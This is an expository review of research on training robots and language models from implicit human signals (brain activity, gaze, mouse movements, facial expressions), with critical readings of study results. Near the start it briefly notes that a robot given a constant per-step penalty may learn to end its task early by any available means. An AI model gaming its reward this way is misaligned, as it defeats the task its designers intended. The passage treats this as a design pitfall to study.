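The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty after each detected error. With the classifier above and a penalty of 1, a wrong action loses 0.75 on average and a right one loses 0.25, so a robot can still learn to prefer right actions. However, even a robot that makes no errors loses 0.25 per step on average, so it may learn to end the task early by any available means.

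A graded reward uses the classifier's estimated probability of an error, p, without a threshold. A reward of 1 − p gives 0.1 to an action that is 90 percent likely to be an error and 0.4 to one that is 60 percent likely. Because this reward is never negative, a robot could accumulate more of it by taking extra actions. A reward of 0.5 − p gives −0.4 and −0.1 to the same two actions, and zero when p is an uninformative 0.5.

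In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used the decoded signal as a reward for a robot that learned while people interacted with it. A person made a gesture, the robot chose an action, and an error-related potential meant that the robot had misunderstood. With seven people and a simulated robot, the classifier's accuracy was 91 percent, averaged over right and wrong actions. The robot learned which gesture went with which action, and the researchers then repeated the test with a real robot. The task suits the signal unusually well because the person alone decides what her gesture means, so she can hardly be mistaken about the right action.

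### Fitting a reward function to the labels

Xu and colleagues tried both a fixed penalty and a third method, in which a program first collects labels and then fits a reward function to them. Five people watched a character act every 1.5 seconds in three simple games, where it moved towards a target, caught falling eggs or crossed a maze. Given one brain response to a wrong move and one to a right move, the classifier scored the wrong move higher 77 percent of the time in the target game, 83 percent in the egg game and 89 percent in the maze. A classifier trained on the egg game and tested on the maze still did so 81 percent of the time, so robot designers might be able to train a classifier on one task and use it on another.

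With the fixed penalty, the program needed a label for every move it made while learning the maze, about 2,070 on average. At 1.5 seconds a move, that is 52 minutes of watching. For the other method, people watched 20 complete games before the program started to learn. Those games provided about 506 labels and took under 13 minutes to watch.

The researchers assumed that an observer has a value Q for each action a in each state s, and that the probability of her choosing that action herself is

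exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / α),

where the sum runs over all the actions b she could choose, and α sets how random she is. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. A program then looks for values that make this probability high for the moves labelled right and low for those labelled wrong. Because it never expects perfect labels, one false detection does not make it reject a good move. The assumption is a little odd where two moves are equally good, though, because it implies that an observer would call each of them an error half the time.

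The program then converts values into rewards. Leaving out a term that smooths the result, the reward for an action is

Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, b),

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is the value of the best action there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The researchers added this to the game's own reward, which depended only on winning or losing. They multiplied it by a weight that started at 3 and fell to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. The program learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals.

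As in the experiments where the weight given to a trainer's facial expressions fades over time, the brain signal speeds up learning but cannot permanently change the goal. People also probably did not watch much of the actual learning. Each session lasted less than 15 minutes and the results average ten training runs, so most of the runs with a fixed penalty presumably reused recorded responses.

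Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals work better than key presses. They asked online workers to mark each move in a maze as right or wrong. Even after the researchers excluded people who marked fewer than half the moves, the rest correctly marked only 74 percent of right moves and 53 percent of wrong ones at 1.5 seconds a move. But most of these workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds, or longer, to mark each move. This is good evidence that brain signals are faster than key presses, but weak evidence that they are more accurate when people have enough time to respond.

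### How close to the wine glass

In those games, everyone agreed on the right move. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, studied something closer to a personal preference. A real robot arm moved past a wine glass, and people differ in how close they will let it come. The 13 participants held a joystick and released it when they thought the arm was going to hit something.

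The classifier learned from the half second after each release. It was right 83 percent of the time when the researchers specified the moment to check, and 70 percent when it had to monitor the whole movement, because a smooth movement has no obvious moment at which it becomes a mistake. The researchers gave each path a weight of 1 minus the probability of an error, then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that favoured the highly weighted paths. The reward depended only on the arm's position around the glass, so a false detection could make the arm swing too wide or too close but could not cause other kinds of mistake.

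In the first experiment, eight people corrected 60 of 224 movements (27 percent) while the arm's settings were random, and 9 of 336 (3 percent) once the arm was adapting. In a more complicated task with five people, corrections fell from 21 to 7.5 percent. The arm ended up passing closer to the glass for some people than for others, and its settings were more like the ones each person had accepted earlier than the ones they had corrected.

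This is the best evidence here that error signals can reveal what a particular person prefers. It would be stronger if Batzianoulis and colleagues had compared their method with one that weighted every path equally, rather than with random settings, which are easy to improve on. The arm adapted after only three to five paths, but the classifier had first required about 400 from each person.

Because the participant held a joystick, the classifier may have detected hand movement rather than a perceived error. In a control experiment, someone else held the joystick while the participant only watched, and the response to bad paths did not differ significantly from when the participant held it. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* cites another study that found the signal when people judged a robot arm purely by their own criteria.

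### Replaying brain signals to a simulated arm

Recent work has tried harder tasks and relied less on live observers. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Nobody watched the arm as it learned. The brain signals came from an older public dataset of 12 people watching a different robot. A neural network trained on the other participants decoded each person's recordings, usually with 70 to 90 percent accuracy. The arm received 1 − p on top of its task reward, where p is the decoded probability that the person perceived an error.

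*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* reports a similar experiment that uses data from the same 12 people, but with a seven-joint arm and a reward of 0.5 − p. The table shows how often the arms succeeded by the end. The sparse reward covers only success and collisions, and the hand-made reward adds points for staying close to a good path.

| Reward | Kim and colleagues, 150,000 steps | Seven-joint arm, 250,000 steps |
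|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 22% |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 39% | 37% at the best weight, 14% at the highest |
| Sparse plus hand-made reward | 54% | Not tested |

Kim and colleagues describe the brain signal's results as comparable to those of the hand-made reward. That description is generous, since the success rates were 39 percent with the brain signal and 54 percent with the hand-made reward, although success varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain. Of the three weights they tried on the brain signal, the highest, 0.7, worked best, whereas the seven-joint arm did best at 0.3. At 0.5, the arm had fewer collisions than with no brain signal but also succeeded less often, perhaps because it became too cautious. A designer would have to find the right weight for each task.

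A more serious doubt is whether the replayed signals carried any information about the arm's performance. The people in the dataset had never seen the arm, so their responses could be informative only if the researchers played recordings of errors when it made a mistake and other recordings when it did not. Neither paper explicitly states a rule for this. If there was such a rule, it already contained the judgement that the observer was supposed to supply, and the brain data added realistic noise. If the recordings simply played in order, the reward was unrelated to what the arm was doing, and something else must explain the improvement. Training with shuffled recordings would help to settle this, but neither paper reports it.

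Kim and colleagues explain the robot arm's longer routes by saying that the aim was to match the user's implicit preferences, but nobody had expressed any preference about those routes. Kim's 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the same experiment with the same figures, so it does not count as a replication.

### Surprise as a penalty

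Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, also trained a simulated car without a live observer, but with a clearer link between the brain signal and the situation. They recorded 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning, and measured the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected. A neural network learned to predict from images of the road whether the P3 would be strong, and was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then used the predicted probability as a penalty in training the simulated car.

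On a new road, the car's driving score, which combines distance covered with a deduction for collisions, was 79 out of 100. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16. A reward function trained on 2,000 explicit comparisons, in which three people chose between two-second clips of driving, scored 66. In a second task, turning left through traffic, the car scored 57, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 45, and the reward function trained on comparisons scored 49.

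Each average comes from five training runs, and the results vary widely between runs, by about 31 points for the brain-based reward and 39 for the comparisons in the braking task. The brain-based reward's advantage over explicit comparisons could easily be luck. It's also unclear which kind of feedback takes less effort to collect, since the comparisons took three people about ten hours, while the brain-based method needed 20 people wearing electrode caps.

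The P3 marks surprise, which can be pleasant, so treating it as a penalty is the designer's choice, as it is with a driver's pulse. The choice is reasonable on a road where most surprises are other cars braking. But a passenger who spots a friend on the pavement may also produce a P3, and a car trained with this penalty would learn to avoid such encounters.

### Measuring blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs near-infrared light differently from oxygen-poor blood. A headband shines light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG, but the blood takes about five to seven seconds to respond, which makes it harder to match a response to the action that caused it.

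Researchers at Tufts University have tried to infer from this signal how well a machine is performing. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) is an early report, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller one. The researchers recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or a cartoon bird. When people only watched, the machine played well at first, then played badly from a random point until the end of the attempt. This suits a slow signal, because the classifier does not have to identify a single bad move.

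The classifier sorted performance into two classes (good or bad) or three (good, poor or terrible). The table gives F1 scores, where higher is better. The ranges cover the six combinations of task and role.

| Data used for training | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that includes the person | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Other people only | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
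| Other people, then a fifth of the person's own data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A model trained on other people therefore performed at about chance. Using some of the person's own data raised the two-level score only slightly above chance. The 0.79 may also be too high, because neighbouring examples overlapped and the researchers may have split them at random, as in the study of motorway drivers.

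Error-related potentials seem to transfer better between people, since Kim and colleagues' network had not been trained on data from the person whose signals it decoded. But their result of 70 to 90 percent is hard to judge without knowing the share of errors in the recordings.

### Training a robot from recorded blood flow

In July 2026, the Tufts group used these recordings to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* describes the experiment, which used data from 21 people. Unlike the replayed EEG, each brain recording stayed paired with the robot action the person was watching or performing at the time. The robot first learned from these pairs and then practised by itself.

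The researchers compared several ways of using the signal. Adding it to the reward made almost no difference. The signal helped most when it changed the robot's estimate of an action's long-run value. If the classifier judged an action to be good, the program raised that estimate by the typical value of a good action, multiplied by the classifier's confidence. Changing the estimate directly has a quicker effect than changing the reward, because the robot must accumulate many rewards before its estimate shifts. But the typical value came from the task, so the brain signal was used only to judge whether an action was good or bad.

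To check whether the verdicts mattered, the researchers reversed some of them at random. The advantage shrank as they reversed more, which shows that the robot did learn from the decoded labels. The replayed EEG experiments lacked this kind of test.

This result doesn't show that the robot learned what anyone wanted. The researchers had trained the classifier to predict whether an action agreed with a computer's near-optimal policy, and they acknowledge that these labels may not match the participant's own judgement. If a participant prefers the robot to lower the cube gently, even if that takes longer, the labels may mark the gentle movement as a mistake. The classifier would then learn to associate her approval with bad performance, and the robot would learn to put the cube down faster.

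## Gaze as evidence of which output a person prefers

Measuring brain signals requires an electrode cap or a headband, but a camera can record where a person looks as she compares two pictures or reads a chatbot's answer. Researchers who study gaze usually also ask people which output they prefer, so they can check their inferences from gaze against those answers. Gaze contains some information about people's choices, but a long look can mean different things depending on what the person is trying to do.

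### What an eye tracker measures

When people look at a page or a picture, their eyes pause on one spot for a few tenths of a second, then jump to another. Each pause is called a fixation. Dwell time is the total time spent looking at one thing, and a revisit is a return to it after looking elsewhere. Suppose a woman choosing between two mugs looks at the blue one for 0.4 seconds, the red one for 0.9 and the blue one again for 0.6. The blue mug has a dwell time of 1 second and one revisit, and the red mug has a dwell time of 0.9 seconds and no revisits.

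Eye trackers also record pupil size. The pupil widens when people are aroused or thinking hard, so its size, like skin conductance, doesn't show whether a response is positive or negative. A bright picture also makes the pupil shrink, even if the viewer loves it, so a system that compared pupil sizes across pictures would have to correct for brightness first.

### Looking longer without liking

People do not always prefer the option they look at longer. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry people how much they would pay for various snacks, then had them choose between pairs of them. In some rounds, people chose the snack they wanted to eat and looked longer at the one they valued more, but in others they chose the snack they wanted to avoid and looked longer at the one they valued less.

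Another 32 people compared circles filled with dots. They looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked to pick that one, and at the circle with fewer when asked to pick that one instead. In both experiments, people looked longer at the option that fitted the question. An experimenter sets the question, but a household robot may not know what a person is looking for. If a woman is searching her mugs for the cracked one so she can throw it away, the robot could wrongly infer that she prefers the cracked mug because she looks at it longest.

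People also look longer at things that confuse them. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reviews research showing that readers pause longer and jump back more often when a sentence is ungrammatical. Bad answers may have a similar effect. For *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of answers to chatbot-style questions, one answer at a time. The readers spent slightly more time per word on the worse answer, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

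Word length cannot explain this, because the better answers had longer words, which usually take more time to read. But the better answers were also longer overall, and people may skim a long answer. The labels "better" and "worse" came from the original raters, so a reader may have disagreed with them.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose someone spends 40 seconds on a good answer of 80 words (0.5 seconds per word) and 27.5 seconds on a poor answer of 50 words (0.55 seconds per word). A system that assumes people spend more time on answers they like more would pick the good answer if it used total time and the poor one if it used time per word.

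### Comparing two pictures

Pictures avoid some of these problems because people can see two at once and do not have to read them. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, showed 30 people a text prompt and two AI-generated images of it. Each person made 60 choices, taking 11 seconds on average. The eye tracker was typically off by about 8 millimetres on the screen, which is accurate enough to tell which image someone was looking at.

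| Average per choice | Chosen image | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 2.30 s | 2.13 s |
| Fixations | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Revisits | 3.3 | 2.9 |

These differences are consistent across people but small. Of the time people spent looking at the two images, only 52 percent went to the one they chose, so dwell time is weak evidence of any one choice.

The researchers then trained a program to predict choices from gaze and tested it on people not in its training data. The location of the last fixation alone predicted 76 percent of choices, and adding the other measures did not improve its accuracy. Without the last fixation, the program was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The location of the first fixation did not help predict choices.

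The last fixation is so informative because people shift their gaze towards the option they are about to choose, a pattern called the gaze cascade. People divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80 percent of the time.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6 percent as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, but this is uncertain because they left out only the location of the last fixation, and the dwell times apparently still included it. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50 to 80 percent over the last second, it gets 0.65 seconds of gaze and the other image gets 0.35. That 0.3-second difference is larger than the total dwell-time difference of 0.17 seconds. Sepulveda and colleagues provide better evidence of an earlier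 effect. They discarded the last two fixations and still found that people had looked longer at the snack they picked.

If most of the information arrives in the last second, gaze saves very little effort, because the person is about to answer anyway. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore say that training a reward function from gaze alone may be premature. Gaze could be more useful when nobody asks for an answer, for example when a robot holds up two mugs and its owner has her hands full.

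### Whether looking helps to form a preference

*The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* describes the 2003 study by Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues that the gaze cascade comes from. People who were choosing the more attractive of two faces looked more and more at their eventual choice in the last 0.6 seconds before they decided. This did not happen when they were choosing the less attractive or the rounder face. Shimojo explained the cascade as a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like, and looking at it makes them like it more.

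If so, gaze would partly cause the preference it is supposed to measure. But later researchers found the same shift of gaze in other kinds of decision. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* notes that the shift occurs even when people choose something they do not want, and attributes it to a general tendency to attend to whatever best fits the decision. That agrees with the snack experiment.

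Experiments that control where people look can test more directly whether looking affects preference. In *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, people preferred the face they had seen for longer 57 percent of the time, but were no more likely to call it rounder. In two experiments in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, people compared a sure gain with a gamble, and the researchers controlled which option they looked at last. When people looked last at a sure 100 points, a gamble with a 50 percent chance of winning had to offer 283 points to seem equally good. When they looked last at the gamble, it had to offer only 266. So looking seems to have some effect on preference, though where people looked last changed the required prize by only about 6 percent.

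Psychologists often explain such effects with the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence for one option or the other until the total reaches a limit, and then she chooses. While she looks at the left option, the evidence in its favour changes at each step by

d × (value of left − θ × value of right) + noise.

While she looks at the right option, it changes by

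d × (θ × value of left − value of right) + noise.

Here d sets the speed of the decision, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the option she is not looking at. Suppose θ is 0.7, d is 1 and both snacks are worth 2 to her. Each step spent looking at the left snack then adds 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 in its favour, apart from noise. If both snacks are worth 8, each step adds 2.4. The model therefore predicts that gaze matters more when both options are good.

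In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) looked for this pattern in four earlier datasets on snack choices and did not find it. The model also predicts that when people choose a snack they had rated lower, they should have looked at it for especially long, but in seven datasets they had not.

Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people often decide first, then look at what they have chosen while their hand is still moving to the key. This explains the gaze cascade and the importance of the last fixation. It does not fully explain why people look longer overall at what they choose, so the researchers conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and what follows it.

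If people look at a picture because they have already decided on it, their gaze gives a system the same answer as their explicit choice, only slightly earlier. If looking also changes the decision, a website that animates one of two pictures may make people like it a little more, which would bias both their gaze and their explicit choice towards it. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed the pictures on the left or right at random, which stops position from favouring either picture but would not remove the effect of an animation.

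### Hesitation and confidence

An explicit comparison shows which output a person picked, but not how sure she was. Response time is an obvious clue to her certainty. In drift-diffusion models, evidence builds up more slowly when two options are about equally good, so a slow answer suggests a small difference in reward. But people also answer slowly because they are careful or were interrupted.

Papadopoulos and colleagues asked people after each choice how confident they were, and tested whether gaze could predict their answers. The best predictor was the number of times a person's gaze switched between the two images. The last column of the table gives the chance that a measure would correctly tell a confident choice from an uncertain one when given one of each.

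| Measure | Choices classified correctly | Correct ranking of two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between images | 66% | 70% |
| All gaze measures | 62% | 67% |
| Response time | 58% | 66% |
| Always answering "uncertain" | 55% | 50% |

Gaze switching has a clear advantage over response time in the middle column, but only a slight one in the last. Switching still adds information beyond timing. When people were unsure, they took longer and also switched more often, at 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 when they were confident.

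The researchers suggest giving confident choices more weight in training, or leaving out uncertain ones. This could help if hesitant answers are careless, but it would distort the result if people hesitate because the images are about equally good. Suppose 100 people compare images A and B, and 60 choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's estimated reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. If 60 of the 100 people hesitated and split evenly, leaving them out means that 30 of the remaining 40 chose A. The estimated difference then rises to about 1.1, even though most of the original 100 found it hard to decide.

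### Webcams, mice and chatbot answers

Laboratory eye trackers are of little use to a company with millions of users, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used ordinary webcams and recorded mouse movements in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 online workers who asked chatbots about topics they had chosen. In 695 tasks, the workers saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second.

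The researchers trained several programs to predict these preferences. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models by direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. The gain in the table is the average score after this training minus the average before it.

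| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| People's stated preferences | Not applicable | 0.11 |

Removing the mouse data hurt accuracy more than removing the gaze data did. The paper's main result, a rise in the gain from 0.12 to 0.35, comes from the version that did not use gaze. Adding gaze to the mouse data made predictions slightly more accurate, but the gain fell to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze learned some of the noise in the webcam data.

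Mouse movements trained a better model than people's stated preferences did, which is also odd because the program learned what the movements meant from those same statements. The comparison was not quite fair, because the training method could give more weight to pairs where the predicted preference was most certain. Stated preferences came without a measure of confidence, so the researchers used a different version of the method for them. The better result may therefore come from knowing how sure each preference is, which a company could also learn by asking people how sure they are.

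The increase in accuracy from 55 to 64 percent is probably overstated too. The researchers selected the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the pairs they later tested the program on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 percent. Adding the selected measures to one of the text-based programs raised its accuracy from 55 to 59 percent. So people's behaviour probably did add information, but perhaps only half as much as the main figures suggest.

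In a small human check, workers rated one language model's answers to 30 questions and scored them higher after the model was trained on preferences predicted from gaze and mouse data together. They did not rate the version trained on mouse data alone, which had the largest gain.

### Scrolling and the length of an answer

The mouse was informative partly because long answers did not fit in their box on the website, so people had to move the mouse there to scroll. For those answers, the mouse closely followed the eyes. For short answers, people could leave the mouse anywhere while they read, and the program relied more on gaze. The same program might do much worse on a touchscreen, or on a page that shows the whole answer at once.

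Scrolling and reading time also depend on an answer's length. People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it, perhaps because they stop reading answers they dislike. But suppose someone finishes a 300-character answer and gives up 600 characters into a 1,500-character one. She has read twice as far into the answer she abandoned. Dividing the distance read by the answer's length gives 100 percent for the short answer and 40 percent for the long one. This measure can also mislead, because people can finish a short answer before they have time to dislike it.

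Chang and colleagues gave their program both versions of this measure, along with the length of each answer, so it could learn to partly correct for length. The program still could not account for every reason a person might scroll to the end of an answer, such as finding it fascinating, needing the useful part at the bottom, or looking for a mistake.

Some of the mouse data may also have recorded the act of choosing. People rated the answers with controls below the text, and some measures covered the whole session, including the time spent rating them. The researchers calculated other versions that excluded their estimate of that time, but the program could use both. If a person's mouse tended to rest on the answer she was about to choose, the program could predict her choice from that, much as the last fixation predicts a key press.

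A further practical limit, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge, is that their program must observe someone reading an answer before scoring it. An ordinary reward model, a program trained to score answers from their text, can evaluate thousands of new answers without anyone reading them.

### Gaze predicted by another model

One way around this limit is to predict where people would look. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used models trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English text to estimate how long a reader would spend on each word of a new answer. A reward model then receives these estimates along with the answer and learns from explicit comparisons as usual.

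On two sets of human comparisons, adding predicted gaze to the reward model improved its accuracy in every version tested. With the language model Llama 3 8B, the best versions raised accuracy from 65.5 to 71.5 percent on one set and from 53.3 to 62.4 percent on the other. The largest improvement the paper reports, 47 percent, is relative to a score worse than chance. Accuracy rose from 41.2 to 60.5 percent on a separate test where random guessing would score about 50.

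It is not obvious how this could work, because nobody's eyes were involved. The gaze model calculates its estimates from the same text that the reward model reads. In symbols,

P(A preferred | text, predicted gaze) = P(A preferred | text).

A perfect reward model would therefore gain nothing from predicted gaze, but an imperfect one could. These reward models each learned from only about 6,000 comparisons, and the gaze model may have learned from its own training data which words readers find difficult or important. Its predictions would then give the reward model a useful summary of the text, like a list of the rare words.

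Adding predicted gaze might also help for reasons unrelated to human gaze. The models that used it had an additional small network to process the gaze estimates, which the plain reward model lacked. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their models only with this plain model. Supplying shuffled gaze estimates, or just the length of each word, would show how much the gaze itself contributes.

Predicted gaze contains no information about the person using the system. The prediction is the same for a woman who reads a paragraph about her own diagnosis three times and a medical student who skims it. Predictions also miss some of the difference in how long people spend reading better and worse answers. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared real and predicted reading times for the same answers, that difference was 0.20 standard deviations in the real data and 0.12 in the predictions.

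### Spreading a reward over words

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze for credit assignment. A reward model normally gives one score to a whole answer, so a language model has to learn from many examples which words earned it. The researchers divided the score R among the words, or pieces of words, according to predicted reading time t:

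reward for word i = R × exp(t_i) / Σ exp(t_j),

where the sum runs over all the words in the answer. Language models trained with this method needed 22 steps instead of 41 to reach their final level in one experiment, and 31 instead of 53 in another. The answers were about as good in the end. This is what one would expect, because the formula does not change an answer's total score.

The speed-up may not depend on gaze. The average predicted scores were 0.27 for verbs, 0.23 for nouns and 0.01 for the word "to". If the formula uses the same scale, an answer containing one of each would give 37 percent of the reward to the verb, 35 percent to the noun and 28 percent to "to", which is close to an even split. Galliamov and colleagues mention earlier work that also sped up training by spreading the reward, but used the reward model's own internal weights on words instead of gaze. They did not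 compare their method with that one or with an even split.

The word that people look at longest is also not always the one that makes an answer good or bad. Numbers had an average predicted score of only 0.04. If a chatbot tells someone to take ten tablets instead of one, the error is entirely in the number, but "ten" would receive a slightly smaller share of the penalty than "tablets".

### Training with real readers

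Other researchers have used recordings of real eyes. Kiegeland (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used eye-tracking data as feedback to train language models to write text with a particular sentiment. Bondar and colleagues used it to teach a model to recognise ungrammatical sentences. Their 153 pairs each consisted of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, and each of the 42 readers saw one sentence from every pair. During training, the researchers added a penalty:

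similarity of the two sentences inside the model × difference in readers' eye movements.

The penalty was large when readers' eyes moved very differently on the two sentences but the model represented them in nearly the same way. The penalty did not depend on which sentence people read more slowly. An explicit label still marked which sentence was correct, and gaze indicated how different the two were.

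On new sentences similar to those in training, this model was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on the labels alone and 76 percent for one whose penalty left out the eye movements. Before any of this training, the model was right 77 percent of the time, so training on the labels alone made it worse, probably because there were so few labels.

The researchers also added predicted gaze for 30 more pairs of sentences. Accuracy stayed at 76 percent on similar sentences and rose from 73.1 to 73.5 percent on less similar ones. The versions with and without the extra pairs both used only counts, such as the number of fixations, averaged across all readers. Counts alone reached 80 percent on similar sentences when the researchers kept readers separate, so averaging seems to have removed much of what made the recordings useful.

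## Reactions compared with explicit comparisons between outputs

The usual argument for recording people's gaze or expressions, even when a company already asks them which output they prefer, is that people react all the time but answer questions only occasionally. The strength of this argument depends on how much one reaction reveals about their preferences and on whether the errors in many reactions cancel out.

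### What each method requires

Suppose a household robot can lay the table in two ways. It can show its owner both and ask which she prefers, or it can use one on Monday and the other on Tuesday and watch her face each time.

Suppose a system wants to learn which of two layouts of a table a user prefers. It can ask her to choose, which requires assuming that she has a preference and usually picks the layout she prefers. If it instead infers her preference from her facial expression, it also has to assume that her expression depends on the layout, and it needs an observation model that describes how. Tiredness can affect her expression too, so if she sees the layouts on different days, a bad night's sleep before seeing the second would count against it. When she compares the layouts side by side, she is equally tired while looking at both, so her tiredness matters much less.

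When a person chooses between two table layouts, the robot also knows that she was judging the layouts, though it may not know whether the napkins or some other feature decided her choice. A frown could be about the napkins, the forks or something unrelated, such as the letter in her hand.

Explicit comparisons take up people's time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers paid people 14 dollars an hour to compare chatbot answers written with and without personal information about them. The task took about half an hour, or 60 cents or more per comparison, though that includes time spent collecting the personal information. Once a camera is running, it can record a thousand reactions for almost nothing. But somebody first has to find out what the reactions mean, and the camera's owner gives up some privacy because it also films everything else in front of it.

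People can correct an explicit answer more easily than a reaction. Someone who presses the wrong button when comparing two outputs may notice and press the other one. She may not know that she frowned, let alone what a robot concluded from it. The robot can ask her before it acts on a frown, but then it relies on her answer rather than her reaction.

### What faces add to answers

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, tested whether people's reactions improve predictions of their preferences that are based on what they say. Each of 194 players played two online games of Space Invaders with an automated partner while a webcam filmed them. In one game, the partner twice came over to help on the player's side of the screen while it still had enemies to shoot on its own side. In the other, it came over only after clearing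 its own side. Afterwards, 60 percent of players said they preferred the partner that helped late, 26 percent preferred the one that helped early, and 14 percent had no preference.

The researchers recruited 360 people but excluded 166 of them, for reasons that included poor internet connections and too little usable video. Even a signal that is easy to collect is therefore not always available.

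They then trained programs to predict which of the three answers a player gave, always testing on a player who was not in the training data. Some programs received only the player's survey answers about each game, such as how annoying the partner was. Others also received 59 measures of the player's gaze, head movements and facial expressions during each game.

The researchers scored the programs by F1, which combines two quantities. For any one answer, precision is the share of the program's predictions of that answer that are right. Recall is the share of the people who gave that answer whom the program identifies. Then

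F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall),

which is low if either quantity is low. The researchers averaged F1 over the three answers. A program that always predicted "late" would have a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 100 percent for that answer, which gives an F1 of 0.75. It would score 0 on the other two answers, so its average would be 0.25. Random guesses that match how common each answer is score about 0.33.

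| Type of program | Survey answers only | Survey answers and nonverbal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Adding nonverbal signals improved three of the four programs and made the other one worse. The gains are less impressive than they look, because each figure is a program's best result across all versions of its inputs. The paper describes four ways of preparing the survey answers and twenty of preparing the nonverbal measures, so the right-hand column may show the best of 80 attempts and the left-hand column the best of four. With only 194 players, the best of 80 will tend to beat the best of four even if the nonverbal measures add no useful information. However, the researchers tuned the programs' settings using survey answers alone, which should have favoured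 the left-hand column.

Adding information about the game, such as the final scores and how long the partner spent on the player's side, raised the best result to 0.60. The researchers did not report a result for survey answers and game information without the faces, so it is unclear how much the faces contributed to that figure.

Survey answers remained the most important input. In a random forest given all the inputs, the two most important measures were how much players liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying they found it, with importance scores of 0.16 and 0.15. The highest score for a nonverbal measure was 0.08, and the top two nonverbal measures mostly reflected blinking in one game and movements of the brows and mouth in the other. The survey's advantage is unsurprising, since asking people whether they liked a partner's behaviour is close to asking which partner they preferred.

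Every program received survey answers, so the experiment cannot show how well a partner could do without them. Candon and colleagues are interested in reactions partly because repeated questions can annoy people. They also point out that a player may be reacting to her own play. For example, a player who grimaces when her spaceship explodes may have no complaint about her partner.

### How much a weak signal is worth

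Information theory offers a way to compare a few good answers with many poor ones. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose either of two outputs is equally likely to be the one a person prefers, and a signal points to the right one with probability p, whichever it is. The signal then carries

1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

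bits. This is 0 for a signal that is right half the time and 1 for a signal that is always right. A signal that is right 64 percent of the time, like the combination of gaze and mouse movements that predicted preferences between chatbot answers, carries about 0.057 bits. A label (a person's stated answer) that is right 90 percent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, or roughly nine times as much.

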